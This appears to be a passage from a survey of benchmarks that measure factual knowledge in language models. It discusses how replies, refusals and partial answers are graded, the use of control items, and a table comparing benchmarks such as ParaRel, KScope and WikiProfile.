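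Aijaz and colleagues had too many replies for a language model to grade, so they searched each one for an accepted name. In a pilot with 200 facts, accepting alternative names raised the number a model was counted as knowing in English from 6 to 30. The final method still disagreed with a language-model grader on 4.6% to 13.4% of replies, mostly by rejecting correct ones, so it would tend to overstate how much knowledge is absent.

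Partial answers and refusals need their own labels. WikiProfile leaves both out of the score, so a question with three correct replies, one incorrect, two partial and two refusals scores 3/4, or 75%. This avoids treating a refusal as an error, but one correct reply and seven refusals would score 100%. Requiring a minimum number of scored replies would prevent this.

Calderon and colleagues compared three ways of handling questions with no gradable reply at all:

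| Rule | Facts excluded, Gemini 3 Pro | Facts excluded, Gemma 3 1B | Facts encoded, Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude a fact if any of its six open tasks has no gradable reply | 5.1% | 45.8% | 17.0% |
| Exclude it only if both tasks of a pair have none (the rule they adopted) | 1.1% | 9.8% | 14.3% |
| As above, but count a partial answer as 0.51 of a correct one | 0.2% | 7.7% | 21.6% |

The choice hardly changes results for strong models. GPT-5's share of directly recalled facts stays between 61.6% and 63.2%. The choice matters more for weak models, which give more replies that the grader cannot classify.

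Refusals can also depend on the prompt. Among the facts that Llama 3.1 8B did not know, it hedged or declined on 51.5% when asked in Arabic and 5.0% when asked in English. A benchmark should therefore report refusals for each wording.

### Control items

To estimate how often guesses or hints succeed, a builder can include the kinds of absent facts described earlier, such as events after a model's training cutoff. The estimate needs a reasonable number of these items, because even if a model passes none of 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

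Testing whether a model notices that a question has no answer is a separate task. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses five kinds of question for this: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value nobody can know yet, an invented entity and an impossible premise.

A benchmark also needs facts that the model is known to have stored, because only these can show how often its tests miss stored knowledge. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) suggests a way to create them. In its experiment, two models learned the same facts about capitals from plain statements, but one had first been trained to answer other forms of request. Both completed the statements almost perfectly (98.3% and 99.9%). When the prompt took the form of a list, the model with the earlier training gave the right answer 97.0% of the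 time, and the model without it 0.2%. A benchmark that used only lists would have classed nearly all of the latter model's facts as absent.

Builders can test facts taught in this way with their full set of wordings and count how many look absent. This requires a model they can train, and a model may store recently taught facts differently from those it learned in its original training.

### The main benchmarks compared

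The table includes sets of tests as well as benchmarks in the narrow sense. "All three" in the last column refers only to the wordings tested.

| Benchmark or method | Unit | Changes of prompt | Replies per prompt | Controls or checks | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience | Question | None | One in the standard test | No known-absent facts | None of the three |
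| ParaRel | Fact | 2 to 20 templates per relation | One | Baseline that always gives the commonest answer | All three |
| SliCK | Fact | Ten sets of solved examples | One greedy, 16 sampled | Fine-tuning test of the classes | Degrees of recall for one wording |
| Search by Yin and colleagues | Fact | Listed paraphrases and searched prompts | Up to 25 search rounds from each wording | False facts and invented organisms | Phrasing-sensitive and probably absent facts |
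| KScope | Question | 20 paraphrases | 100 in total | Statistical test against uniform guessing | Consistent, conflicting and absent answers, but not the effect of wording |
| Hua and colleagues | Question | 12 templates for instructions and format | One greedy | People marked a sample of replies | Sensitivity to instructions and format |
| Faghih and colleagues | Question | Filtered paraphrases | One, without sampling | People checked a sample of paraphrases | All three |
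| WikiProfile | Fact | Two phrasings, two directions, source text, multiple choice and thinking | Eight | Second grader and review of failed items | Facts stored but not recalled; all three if analysed by phrasing |
| Dutta and colleagues | Fact | Two wordings, then pressure from a user | One at temperature 0 | Neutral histories and a blind audit | Answers lost under pressure |
| Aijaz and colleagues | Fact | Arabic and English | Eight | Repeat run on 5,004 facts | Degrees of recall for one wording in each language |
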